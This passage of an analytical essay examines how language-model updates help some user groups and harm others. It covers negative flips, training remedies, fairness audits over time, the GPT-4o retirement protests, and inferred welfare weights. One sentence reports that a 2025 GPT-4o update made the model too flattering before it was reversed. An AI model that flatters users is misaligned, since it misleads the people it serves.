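| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple-choice questions | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |

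Some of these flips are probably due to luck. The models answered the multiple-choice questions without working through them first, so the old version must have guessed some answers correctly, and the new version could easily guess wrong on the same questions. Flips on multiple-choice questions were most common where the old version had been unsure, which fits this explanation. But on programming tasks, the old version's confidence did not reliably predict which answers would flip, so luck and difficulty do not explain all of the flips.

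The wording of a request can also determine whether a user gains or loses from an update. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used the same two prompts to have successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. One prompt asks directly for a grade from 0 to 3. The other asks the model to rate how well the passage answers each of several questions, and a fixed procedure turns the ratings into a grade.

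When Gemini 2.5 Flash was updated to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose with both prompts, but 4.8% of judgments got worse with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the list of questions. When GPT-4o Mini was updated to GPT-5 Mini, accuracy on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct prompt but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions. Two companies with the same task could get opposite results from the GPT update because they used different prompts.

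Yu and colleagues sometimes describe their negative flip rates as shares of formerly correct judgments, but their accuracy figures fit only if the rates are shares of all judgments. With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini had a negative flip rate of 28.0%, and accuracy over both sets of queries fell about 21 points, from roughly 58% to 37%. Losing 28% of the formerly correct judgments would have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points. For the Gemini update, 4.8% and 11.5% of all judgments correspond to roughly 11% and 23% of the formerly correct ones.

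### Training and routing to prevent flips

One way to prevent negative flips is to train the new version to stay close to the old one where the old one did well. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains an adapter for one task, such as summarizing dialogues. When the base model changes, the company has to train a new adapter, which may fail on cases the old one handled.

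Their method trains the new adapter a little further. For each token in the training text, it checks whether the adapted model currently predicts the right one. If so, training keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the ordinary new version. If not, training pulls them towards the old version's. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i\, D_i^{\text{old}} + (1-m_i)\, D_i^{\text{new}}\big],$$

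where $D_i^{\text{old}}$ and $D_i^{\text{new}}$ measure how far the model's probabilities for token $i$ are from each version's, and $m_i$ is 1 if the current prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise.

On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy at about 73%, but 10.3% of all cases flipped from right to wrong. The MUSCLE method cut these flips by 41% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Higher accuracy alone reduces flips, but total errors fell by only 24%, so MUSCLE seems to have specifically protected the cases the old model got right.

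MUSCLE helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3% to 30%. Using MUSCLE to pull Phi 1.5 towards the much weaker Phi 1 reduced flips by only 2% and lowered accuracy to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the new version could inherit the old one's biases.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, apply the same idea to training on people's preferences. In direct preference optimization, training can make the preferred answer less likely than it was at the start, as long as the rejected answer becomes less likely still. FlipGuard treats a drop in the preferred answer's probability as a sign of a negative flip and adds a term to the loss:

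$$L = L_{\text{preference}} - \gamma\, \mathbf{1}[\text{flip}]\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $y$ is the preferred answer to request $x$, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\mathbf{1}[\text{flip}]$ is 1 if the probability has dropped by more than a small margin and 0 otherwise. The extra term makes the preferred answer more likely again and has no effect on cases that have not got worse.

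Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers before and after preference training. On a general dataset, ordinary training made 39.9% of answers worse, and FlipGuard reduced this to 31.9%. On a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility, FlipGuard reduced the share from 53.6% to 28.0%, whereas keeping the model close to its starting point on every example reduced it only to 41.9%. On a third dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, FlipGuard reduced the share that got worse from 32.2% to 28.3% but also reduced the share that improved from 50.0% to 44.1%, so protecting some users from losses can deprive others of gains.

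A developer can also keep the old version running and send it the requests the new version is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this in three cases, sending 10% of requests to the old version each time. They ranked requests by signals such as how much the two versions' probabilities for an answer differed. This recovered 27% to 31% of the negative flips but lost some of the new version's correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one case, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The last gain was about three of 164 programming problems, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results.

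All three remedies depend on judging whether an answer got better or worse, which is a problem when users disagree. In the earlier example, groups A and B send identical requests, but A wants the output 0 and B wants 1. If an update moves the output from 0.2 to 0.1, the answer gets better for A and worse for B. A judge trained mostly on A's preferences would score this change as an improvement, so neither MUSCLE nor FlipGuard would correct B's loss.

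### From single cases to groups of users

A negative flip doesn't necessarily leave a person worse off, because the same person may benefit from other changes. Suppose 5% of requests flip from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, at random and independently of who sends them. Someone who sends 20 requests has about a 16% chance of getting fewer good answers than before, and someone who sends 200 has about a 1% chance. Losses in this example are due to chance, and they become less likely as a person sends more requests.

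Losses concentrated in one group don't average out, and a low overall flip rate can hide them. In the opening example, a fifth of users lost ten points, so at least 10% of their requests must have been negative flips. That minimum is only 2% of all users' requests, or 2.9% of the formerly correct ones. The lowest rate that Sheng and Lu found was almost as high. A developer therefore has to count flips separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to each.

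Few researchers have tracked how models' treatment of groups changes between versions, and those few did not find steady improvement. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 language models to invent diverse user profiles and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how strongly a character's name, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation predicted the character's social class, education, occupation and interests. On their scale, 0 means no association and values above 1 mean a very strong one.

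The average stereotyping score fell from 0.80 in GPT-3.5 to 0.71 in GPT-4 and 0.68 in GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 in GPT-4.1 and 0.95 in GPT-5. The score measures stereotypes in invented characters, not how well the models serve real people from these groups, so a model could write more stereotyped characters and still give everyone better answers.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, come closer to measuring how well a model represents different people. They gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them answer another as that person would. They checked whether the two sets of answers were related in the same way as among 2,058 real respondents.

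Of three Llama releases with 70 billion parameters, the newest did worst on all three measures. It got the direction of the relationship right for 10 of 14 pairs of questionnaires, while each older release got 13 right. With only 14 pairs, the ranking could easily change in a larger test, so this is weak evidence that the newest release is worse, but it is a reason to test each release again.

### How long a fairness test stays valid

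Even a careful test of how a model treats different groups can quickly become outdated. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up, keeping the pitch the same while varying the founder's name and university. The study used 248,400 requests in three rounds over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service.

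That model's behavior had changed somewhat by 2026. Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than others in 2025, but 0.37 more in 2026. The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to zero. None of the nine differences passed the strictest statistical test individually, but a joint test of all nine showed a significant change. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite-university gap of 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

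Facchini cannot tell whether the provider had changed the model itself or only how it ran the model. Either way, a company that relies on the test cannot assume that an earlier result still applies just because the model has the same name.

Every successor also favoured founders from elite universities, though the form of the bias sometimes changed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. With its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,400, so checking only the amounts would have suggested that the bias had mostly gone.

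The founders in this experiment are the people a model judges, not its users, but the same problem affects any test of how well a model serves a user group. If a model serves Finnish speakers well in a January test and the provider changes it in March, the test is weak evidence of how well it serves them in April.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Test scores don't measure how much a change matters to users, but the many public protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o give some evidence. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructs the dates from OpenAI's release records. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o that day but, after the protests, restored it within days as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with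 about two weeks' notice.

GPT-4o had also changed while it was available. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it too flattering, then reversed the update. In September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Developers can still pay to use a fixed version from November 2024 in their own software, but OpenAI has not released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew.

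Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as prompts and working routines people had built around it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment, often describing the model as a friend or a source of comfort. Some posts did both.

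Many people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model. Among posts about losing a choice, 28% also mentioned users' rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of other posts. In the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Talk of grief or friendship was not significantly more common in posts about losing a choice. This suggests that people felt the loss of control separately from the loss of the model, though the posts cannot prove what caused the protest.

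Wu collected a larger set of 61,846 posts in several languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. People's reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o included the value they had built up through long use and the view that its replacements were inadequate. Wu concludes that a newer version can replace an older one technically without replacing it for its users. A person who has spent months learning how a model responds loses the use of some of that knowledge when the model is retired, even if the new one scores higher on every test.

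Neither study shows how many people were worse off. The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical of ChatGPT's users. People who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag, and some unhappy users may have said nothing or left. Users who leave stop supplying data that could influence later versions. Some who protested in the first week may also have come to like GPT-5 once they were used to it.

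The posts don't show why GPT-5 suited these users less. Improving the model for other users may have taken up capacity or changed parameters that GPT-4o's style had depended on. OpenAI may also have changed the style deliberately. According to Wu, the company listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance on the model as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so OpenAI may have wanted to remove some of what these users missed.

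To test the capacity explanation, a developer could train a model of GPT-5's size to use either style on request and compare it with two models, each trained for only one style. If it matched both, capacity would not explain the loss. Whatever the result, limited capacity in one network did not force OpenAI to remove GPT-4o in August 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were separate models, and OpenAI offered both when it brought GPT-4o back.

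### Two tests for an update

Economists have two standard ways to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others. One is the Pareto test, which a change passes only if it makes nobody worse off and at least one person better off. An update that takes one user in five from 70% to 60% fails, however much the others gain. Every update in Sheng and Lu's five main pairs would fail if the test were applied to single requests. The test is less strict when applied to people, because a user's positive flips can make up for the negative ones.

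Still, a developer with millions of users could almost never be sure that an update passes the Pareto test. If one person preferred the old wording of an answer, an update that corrected dangerous medical advice for everyone else would fail.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a more permissive approach. Under Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Suppose 80 of 100 users would each pay up to $3 a month for the new version, a total of $240. If the other 20 would each need $10 a month to make up for losing the old one, compensation would cost $200 and the update passes. At $15 each, it would cost $300 and the update fails. The average score could be 0.76 in both cases, because it doesn't measure how much a good answer is worth to each person.

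An update passes Hicks's test if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. Suppose the 20 losers would each need $15 in compensation but could pay only $8 to keep the old version. They could raise $160, which is less than the $240 the new version is worth to the winners, so the update passes. It fails Kaldor's test because compensating the losers would take $300. People often demand more to give something up than they could pay to keep it, especially if they have little money, so the choice of test can decide the result.

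GPT-4o's removal fails the Pareto test if even one protester was really worse off. Applying the other test would require knowing how much GPT-5 was worth to the users who benefited, which the studies of protest posts don't measure. The result also depends on how loss is measured. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for comfort might have paid a lot to keep it, yet be better off later for depending on it less. Posts from the weeks of the protest are too early to show whether that happened.

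Both approaches also leave out who gains and who loses. An update that makes the worst-served users worse off can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if other users gain enough, even if the provider never compensates the losers. A provider could compensate them by charging them less, but it would first have to identify them. Letting users keep the old version is a simpler form of compensation.

### Keeping old versions available

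If the old version stays available on the same terms, people who gain from the new version can switch and the others can stay. This comes close to satisfying the Pareto test without anyone having to measure gains and losses. It also restores the choice that many of the protesters wanted.

Letting users choose between the old and new versions works only if they can tell which serves them better. A user may notice a colder tone at once but not a small increase in factual errors. The old version also has to stay unchanged. Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 and the switching of models in ChatGPT show that keeping the same name doesn't guarantee this.

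Returning everyone to the old version would make other users worse off. When Yu and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using the direct prompt, the update made 6.7% of judgments worse, but going back would have made 21.8% worse. Companies may be tempted to go back when older models become cheaper, but judging by these figures, that can hurt more users than the update did. Letting each user pick a version avoids this problem.

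Keeping several versions available costs money because the provider has to reserve computers for each one, test it and fix newly discovered security problems in it. Much of this cost does not depend on how many people use the version. If an old model costs $200,000 a month to keep, that is $2 per user with 100,000 remaining users, but $20 per user with 10,000. Small groups with unusual needs are therefore the most expensive per user to protect this way, and they also have little influence on training.

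Keeping an old version available also keeps its faults in use. If a company replaces a model because it encourages unhealthy dependence, the people most eager to keep it may include those at greatest risk. The provider could still give longer notice or help people move their prompts and conversation history to the new version. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways for people to preserve parts of a relationship with a model when it changes.

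Businesses need to know which version they are using and how long it will be available. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model, and that they gave less notice than promised in the two cases that could be checked. Facchini proposes attaching a record of the model version to every answer and repeating fairness tests whenever the model changes. Someone who downloads an open model can keep the same version indefinitely, but has to pay for the computers that run it.

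## Whether capacity allocation amounts to welfare weighting

To judge an update that helps some users and hurts others, a developer has to decide how much each person's gains and losses count. One argument holds that the developer already decided this by training the model:

1. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the user groups' losses.
2. A group's welfare falls as its loss rises, at the same rate in every group.
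3. Capacity binds, so serving one group better means serving another worse.
4. The trained model therefore gives the result that a planner would choose if the planner put certain weights on the groups' welfare, and anyone who studies the result can work out those weights.

The weights in the last step are implied welfare weights. If the argument works, users could use the model a company trained to check its claim that it values them all equally.

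### From decisions back to weights

The closest formal version of the argument comes from Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They treat a classifier's decisions, such as who gets a loan, as a good that a planner hands out from a fixed budget. The planner maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\, u(x_i, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the amount that person $i$ receives, $x_i$ describes the person, and $w_i$ is the weight on that person's welfare. Let $m_i$ be the extra utility that person $i$ would get from a little more of the good. At the best allocation, $w_i m_i$ must be the same for everyone, because otherwise the planner could raise the total by moving a little from one person to another. The weights are therefore

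$$w_i = \frac{k}{m_i},$$

with the same constant $k$ for everyone. Someone who already has so much that a little more would hardly help must have a high weight, or the planner would have given some of it to others.

Hu and Chen prove that welfare weights exist for any set of decisions that minimizes a loss. They write that computer scientists have been "unwittingly cast as partial social planners".

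The proof never uses the fact that the decisions came from minimizing a loss, which weakens it as evidence about values. Suppose someone rolls dice to divide a good among three people, who get 6, 3 and 1 units. If utility is the logarithm of the amount, the implied welfare weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If utility is the square root, they are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Weights can be found that fit the allocation even though nobody weighed anyone's welfare, and their values depend on the utility function the analyst assumes.

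Yes-or-no decisions provide even less information about the weights. If each person's weight $w_i$ times their gain from a loan is the same, the planner is indifferent to who gets a given number of loans. The weights then fit the decisions but don't explain why these people got the loans.

Hu and Chen's planner can also take a little from one person and give it to another without affecting anyone else. A developer can't do this with shared parameters, since changing one parameter can change the answers for every group. Welfare weights fit a shared network only if they make the weighted sum of the groups' gradients zero, which is the condition for a Pareto-stationary point. This sets one equation per parameter but provides only one weight per group. If two groups' gradients are $(1, -2)$ and $(-4, 8)$, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the sum zero. If the second gradient is $(-4, 7)$, no weights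 do. Because weights fit a shared network only under special conditions, finding some that fit is more informative than it is for the planner's allocation.

### How economists infer weights from policies

Economists have long worked backwards from policies in this way. Inverse-optimum studies infer the welfare weights that would make a country's existing tax system the best one. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2014) does this for the United States with tax returns from 2012. Because taxes affect behaviour, a tax cut worth one dollar to somebody can cost the government more or less than a dollar. Giving a dollar to people with high incomes costs only about $0.65, because they earn more when their tax rates fall. Giving a dollar to people with low incomes costs about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to get a larger tax credit. A planner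 who thought this tax system was the best possible would have to value a dollar for the poorest about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the richest.

Hendren also interprets these weights as prices. By making taxes less progressive, the government could turn one dollar for the poor into $1.77 for the rich, regardless of what anyone thinks either group deserves. As prices, the weights extend the Kaldor and Hicks tests by including the cost of paying the compensation. They vary from place to place, and an estimate for France puts the weight on the richest close to zero because tax cuts for them would nearly pay for themselves.

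Even when people design a policy deliberately, the weights it implies may not express their views about whose welfare matters. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated weights from the detailed tax plans of four parties in the 2002 Dutch election. All four gave middle-income people more weight than the poor, and gave the rich a weight near zero. The parties' weights differed little from one another or from those implied by the existing tax system. Jacobs and colleagues call these "political weights", since a party's plan may also reflect its wish to win votes or join a government.

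The welfare weight on a group can differ from the priority it gets, as Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA shows. The programme ranked households by a poverty score to decide which would receive payments, and indigenous households ranked 47% higher than others with similar characteristics. This looks like a preference for them. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) checked how much each kind of household gained, which was possible because the programme had started in 320 randomly selected villages while 186 others waited.

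Indigenous households gained much more than others. A planner who valued everyone equally would have ranked indigenous households higher still, so the actual ranking implies that their weight was 11.7% lower. The estimate counts only consumption, children's sick days and missed school days, and gives no value to any other benefit of the programme that differed between households.

### Capacity, weight and benefit

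A network that has to divide its capacity between two groups can show the same pattern. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the shares of capacity that serve each group, with $c_A + c_B = 1$, and let each group's loss be

$$L_u = \frac{k_u}{c_u},$$

where $k_u$ measures how hard the group is to serve. Group A supplies 80% of the data and group B 20%, which are also their shares of the users. Training minimizes $0.8\,L_A + 0.2\,L_B$. At the minimum, moving a little capacity between the groups cannot help, so

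$$0.8\,\frac{k_A}{c_A^2} = 0.2\,\frac{k_B}{c_B^2}.$$

If the groups are equally hard to serve, with $k_A = k_B = 1$, capacity splits 2:1, and the losses are 1.5 for A and 3 for B. If B is four times as hard to serve, with $k_B = 4$, capacity splits equally, and the losses are 2 for A and 8 for B.

Treating loss as lost welfare and solving the same equation for the weights instead of the capacities gives implied weights proportional to $c_u^2/k_u$. The table adds two cases in which the developer fixes the split by some other rule.

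| How the developer divides capacity | $k_A$, $k_B$ | Capacity for A and B | Losses of A and B | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize average loss | 1, 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Minimize average loss | 1, 4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Equalize the losses | 1, 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 5 and 5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Match capacity to group size | 1, 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.25 and 5 | 0.94 and 0.06 |

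From the first row to the second, B's share of capacity rises from a third to a half, but its weight stays at 0.2. B gets more capacity because each unit now lowers its loss more, just as PROGRESA could give indigenous households priority without valuing them more. B is still worse off than in the first row. A group's share of capacity therefore doesn't show how much its welfare counts or how well the model serves it.

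The last row implies that each member of A counts four times as much as each member of B, even though it may look like the fairest rule because each person gets the same share of capacity. Equal losses imply that each member of B counts 16 times as much as each member of A. Only the first two rows weight every person equally, and in the second, B's loss is four times A's.

One couldn't infer any of this from the losses alone. Losses of 2 and 8 could also come from $k_A = 0.5$ and $k_B = 6$, with a quarter of the capacity for A and three quarters for B, and the implied weights would then be about 0.57 and 0.43. Working out the weights requires knowing how much each group's loss would change if the split changed. A developer can estimate this by training several versions with different data shares, but users and outside researchers usually can't.

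Hendren's second reading also applies here. When the losses are 2 for A and 8 for B, a small shift of capacity from A to B lowers B's loss by four units for every unit it adds to A's. Weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B reflect that exchange rate, which depends on the network and the data. They reflect a value judgment only if someone who knew the rate chose not to shift more capacity.

### Outcomes that fit many weights

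The argument holds only if limited capacity forces a trade-off between groups. Under realizability, when one set of parameters serves every group as well as possible, the outcome is consistent with any weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes this case for simple linear networks. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the Pareto frontier is a single point, and every set of weights leads to it. A developer who did not care about group B could therefore still end up with a model that served B as well as possible.

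The weights can also remain uncertain when the capacity limit binds. Under the equal-marginal-value rule of Scherlis and colleagues, a network may drop a feature that only Finnish speakers need. Suppose giving that feature a little capacity would lower their loss at a rate of $100\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rule's threshold. The weight on Finnish speakers is then at most 0.01, but any weight from zero to 0.01 would produce the same outcome.

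These cases limit what outsiders can infer about a developer's values. The developer has less of an excuse, because the training weights are in the training code and data, whether or not outsiders can infer them from the outcome.

### Outcomes that fit no weights

Some points on the Pareto frontier do not minimize any weighted sum of the groups' losses. Suppose a developer can choose between three models. The first has losses of 1 for group A and 9 for group B, the second has losses of 9 and 1, and a balanced third has losses of 6 and 6. The balanced model is on the frontier because neither of the others is better for both groups. With equal weights, its weighted loss is 6, while each of the others has 5. Shifting weight towards A lowers the first model's weighted loss, and shifting it towards B lowers the second's, so the balanced model never has the lowest weighted loss.

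According to *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), weighted sums can reach only the convex part of a frontier, the part that bends towards zero loss for everyone. Economists and engineers call the other points on the frontier unsupported.

Hu and colleagues prove that unsupported points are common in linear networks that are too narrow for their tasks. The narrowest such network compresses each input into a single number and predicts every output from it. With three tasks, its achievable results form four curved surfaces, and the most balanced outcome can lie in a valley where several of them meet. Optimising a weighted sum doesn't reach the valley because, on each surface, the sum improves as the result moves away from the valley and towards one that suits one or two tasks.

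They tested this on data about the forces in a moving robot arm. They trained a narrow network with 100,000 random sets of weights, and the results clustered where it did well on only one or two of the three tasks. MGDA, a specialized method that recomputes the weights at each step, found balanced results that none of the weighted sums reached.

This seems to conflict with experiments by Xin and colleagues, in which such methods found no solutions that a tuned weighted sum could not. But those experiments used large translation networks, while the proof covers only linear networks at two extreme widths, with the same inputs for every task. It isn't clear how common unsupported points are in language models.

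A defender of the argument can reply that if training really minimizes a weighted sum, the outcome always fits the weights used in training. Unsupported points matter when the developer chooses a model in another way. A developer who follows the worst-off rule picks the balanced model. So does one who minimizes the sum of squared losses, which is 72 for the balanced model and 82 for each of the others. Both developers have a clear view about how to treat the groups, but no pair of fixed weights expresses it.

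Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can also randomize, using one model for some requests and another for the rest. Using each of the two extreme models half the time gives both groups an average loss of 5, lower than the balanced model's 6. Once the developer allows such mixtures, the balanced model is no longer on the frontier, and every remaining point is optimal for some set of weights. But a person with one important medical question may care little about the average, because there is an even chance that the answer comes from the model with a loss of 9 for their group.

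Training can also stop short of the frontier. Suppose the network in the capacity example, with $k_A = 1$ and $k_B = 4$, uses 40% of its capacity for each group and wastes the other 20%. The losses are 2.5 and 10. Splitting the full capacity evenly would reduce them to 2 and 8, which every planner who cares at all about either group would prefer. Yet the formula $c_u^2/k_u$ still gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so an analyst who applied it without checking for waste would attribute a poor result to a planner's values.

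The Dutch study had a similar problem. The weights on the very rich were slightly negative, which would mean that the parties wanted to make rich people worse off even if everyone else lost out too. The negative weights disappear if the rich respond less strongly to taxes than Jacobs and colleagues assumed. When an inferred weight makes so little sense, an error in the analyst's model or a mistake by the policymaker is at least as likely as a wish to harm anyone.

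### When loss is a poor measure of welfare

So far the example has assumed that one unit of loss does the same harm in both groups. Suppose instead that it does $a_u$ units of harm to group $u$. The training weight $p_u$ is then the product of the welfare weight and this rate, up to a constant, so

$$w_u \propto \frac{p_u}{a_u}.$$

If a unit of loss harms B four times as much as it harms A, training weights of 0.8 and 0.2 imply welfare weights of about 0.94 and 0.06. The model is the same, but each member of A now counts four times as much as each member of B. For example, B might be people who use a chatbot to understand letters from their doctor, and A might be people who use it to write party invitations.

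The developer can't learn $a_u$ from the training data. Björkegren and colleagues could separate benefit from weight because they had a randomized trial that measured what households gained. A chatbot company would need similar evidence, for instance from giving an improved version to randomly chosen people in each group and measuring how much it helped them. Even then, someone would have to decide how to compare the benefit of a clearer medical letter with that of a funnier invitation.

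Training on people's choices between answers creates a further gap between training weights and welfare weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that how much a person likes an answer depends on a list of its features, and that $\theta_n$ records how much person $n$ cares about each one. For a request $z$ with two possible answers, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features and $q_z$ the probability that the model gives the first answer. The model's impact is

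$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(q_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big],$$

and person $n$'s welfare, compared with choosing answers by tossing a coin, is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$.

In this framework the achievable impacts form a convex set, so every efficient outcome is optimal under some set of welfare weights and there are no unsupported points. The result assumes that the list of features covers everything people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the guarantees become approximate if the list leaves something out or if training changes how the model represents answers.

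If the requests in training resemble those the model receives later, training on everyone's pooled choices provably has the same average impact as picking a random labeller (a person who supplied choices) for each request and following that person's choice. A group's share of the labellers therefore works like a share of the votes, not a weight on welfare.

Suppose 80% of labellers slightly prefer answer X, by 1 unit, and 20% strongly prefer answer Y, by 10 units. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the trained model gives X 80% of the time. Compared with tossing a coin, each person in the majority gains 0.3 units and each person in the minority loses 3, an average loss of 0.36 per person. Always giving Y would produce an average gain of 0.6 over the coin toss.

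Mixing the two answers is consistent only with welfare weights of about 0.91 and 0.09, and with those weights every other mix would be equally good. A developer who recruited labellers in proportion to the population, hoping to count everyone equally, would have trained a model that implies some people count more than others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their framework to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Pooled training left some of them worse off than random answers would have. So did maximizing total welfare, which shows that some people can lose even when the developer measures welfare correctly and weights everyone equally.

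### Weights that nobody chose

A developer might accept all the calculations and still deny having made a judgement about anyone. Group B's training weight might be 0.2 because the company could find only that much text. Björkegren and colleagues list several reasons why the values inferred from a decision may differ from the decision-maker's own. The decision-maker may have had false beliefs about who would benefit, or used information that the analyst lacks. There may also be no single decision-maker, as when a policy results from negotiation.

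During training, one team may collect the data, another may set the sampling rule, and a third may recruit the labellers, without anyone calculating the combined effect. If the losses of group B's members have less influence on the model as a result, it would still be wrong to say that the company values those members less.

Climate economics shows how much such technical weights can matter. Some climate models compute the policy that maximizes total welfare across the world's regions. An extra dollar adds more welfare in a poor region than in a rich one, so with equal weights the optimal policy would also move income from rich regions to poor ones. Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, which are inversely proportional to the marginal utility of income. If utility is the logarithm of income, a person in a region with an average income of $50,000 counts ten times as much as one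 in a region with an average of $5,000.

In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, Stanton (2010) explains that modellers run a model without transfers between regions, calculate the weights from the result, and then rerun the model with those weights. Descriptions of the models often present this as a way to equalize the price of capital. According to Stanton, hardly any users of the models know that the weights exist.

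Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, distinguishes two uses of these weights. An economist can use them to predict what competitive markets would do, without saying that the result is good. Using them to recommend a policy requires a separate argument that they are fair. In Lang's simulations, replacing them with equal weights raised the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 by about 15%, mainly because equal weights gave more weight to Africa, the region that climate change harms most. When carbon prices could differ between regions, equal weights lowered total emissions by 21%.

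The distinction suggests that an unintended training weight becomes a judgement when a developer uses it to justify a decision that affects people. Reporting that a model has an average loss of 3.2 only describes the model. But if the developer releases the model because 3.2 is lower than the old version's average, the decision relies on the weights in that average. The developer then needs to justify those weights, and cannot do so just by explaining that the text was easy to find.

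### What a developer who knows the weights is responsible for

Suppose a developer measures how the groups' losses trade off and finds that each speaker of a small language counts a quarter as much as the average user. That weight may have been an oversight, but a developer who then trains the next model on the same data mix is choosing to keep it. Björkegren and colleagues see their method partly as a tool for correcting such weights, because policymakers can change a programme if they find that it implies values they don't hold.

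A developer who knows how much weight different users' preferences receive need not make the weights equal, since extra weight may help little where text is scarce, and some preferences may deserve none. Equal weight per person, per request and per language are also different rules. The developer owes users a reason for the rule, one they could examine and dispute.

Equal weights per person may not satisfy group B either. In the second row of the table, everyone counts equally and B's loss is 8. B's members could reasonably complain that the model serves them badly, even though nobody has undervalued them. Reducing their loss to 5 would raise A's from 2 to 5 and the average from 3.2 to 5. Someone who refuses that trade may care equally about members of both groups but reject giving priority to the worst off.

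Rules that compare groups' results can also do harm. The developer could equalize the losses by raising A's to 8, which would help nobody. Hu and Chen studied fairness rules that require a classifier to treat two groups similarly, and proved that tightening such a rule can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that guaranteeing a minimum level of service amounts to changing the weights, even if the developer leaves the stated weights alone. Under a guarantee, the planner acts as if person $n$ had a weight of $w_n + \eta_n$, where $\eta_n$ is positive only if the guarantee changes the outcome for that person. The same holds for groups in the capacity example. If the developer promises that B's loss will not exceed 5, the effective weights become 0.8 for A and 3.2 for B. The promise adds 3 to B's original weight of 0.2, and this increase shows how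 much A must give up for B's sake. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data on chatbot answers, guarantees kept everyone at or above the promised level but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whom the model could protect only by making others much worse off.

The weights also leave out the developer's choice of total capacity, which may matter more to group B. If the developer doubles the network's capacity and keeps the training weights at 0.8 and 0.2, A's loss falls from 2 to 1 and B's from 8 to 4. B is then better off than it would be with a weight of 0.8 in the smaller network. The implied weights stay the same, so a developer who checked only the weights would miss the improvement. A company that can afford the larger network is therefore responsible for the size of the network as well as for how it weights the groups.

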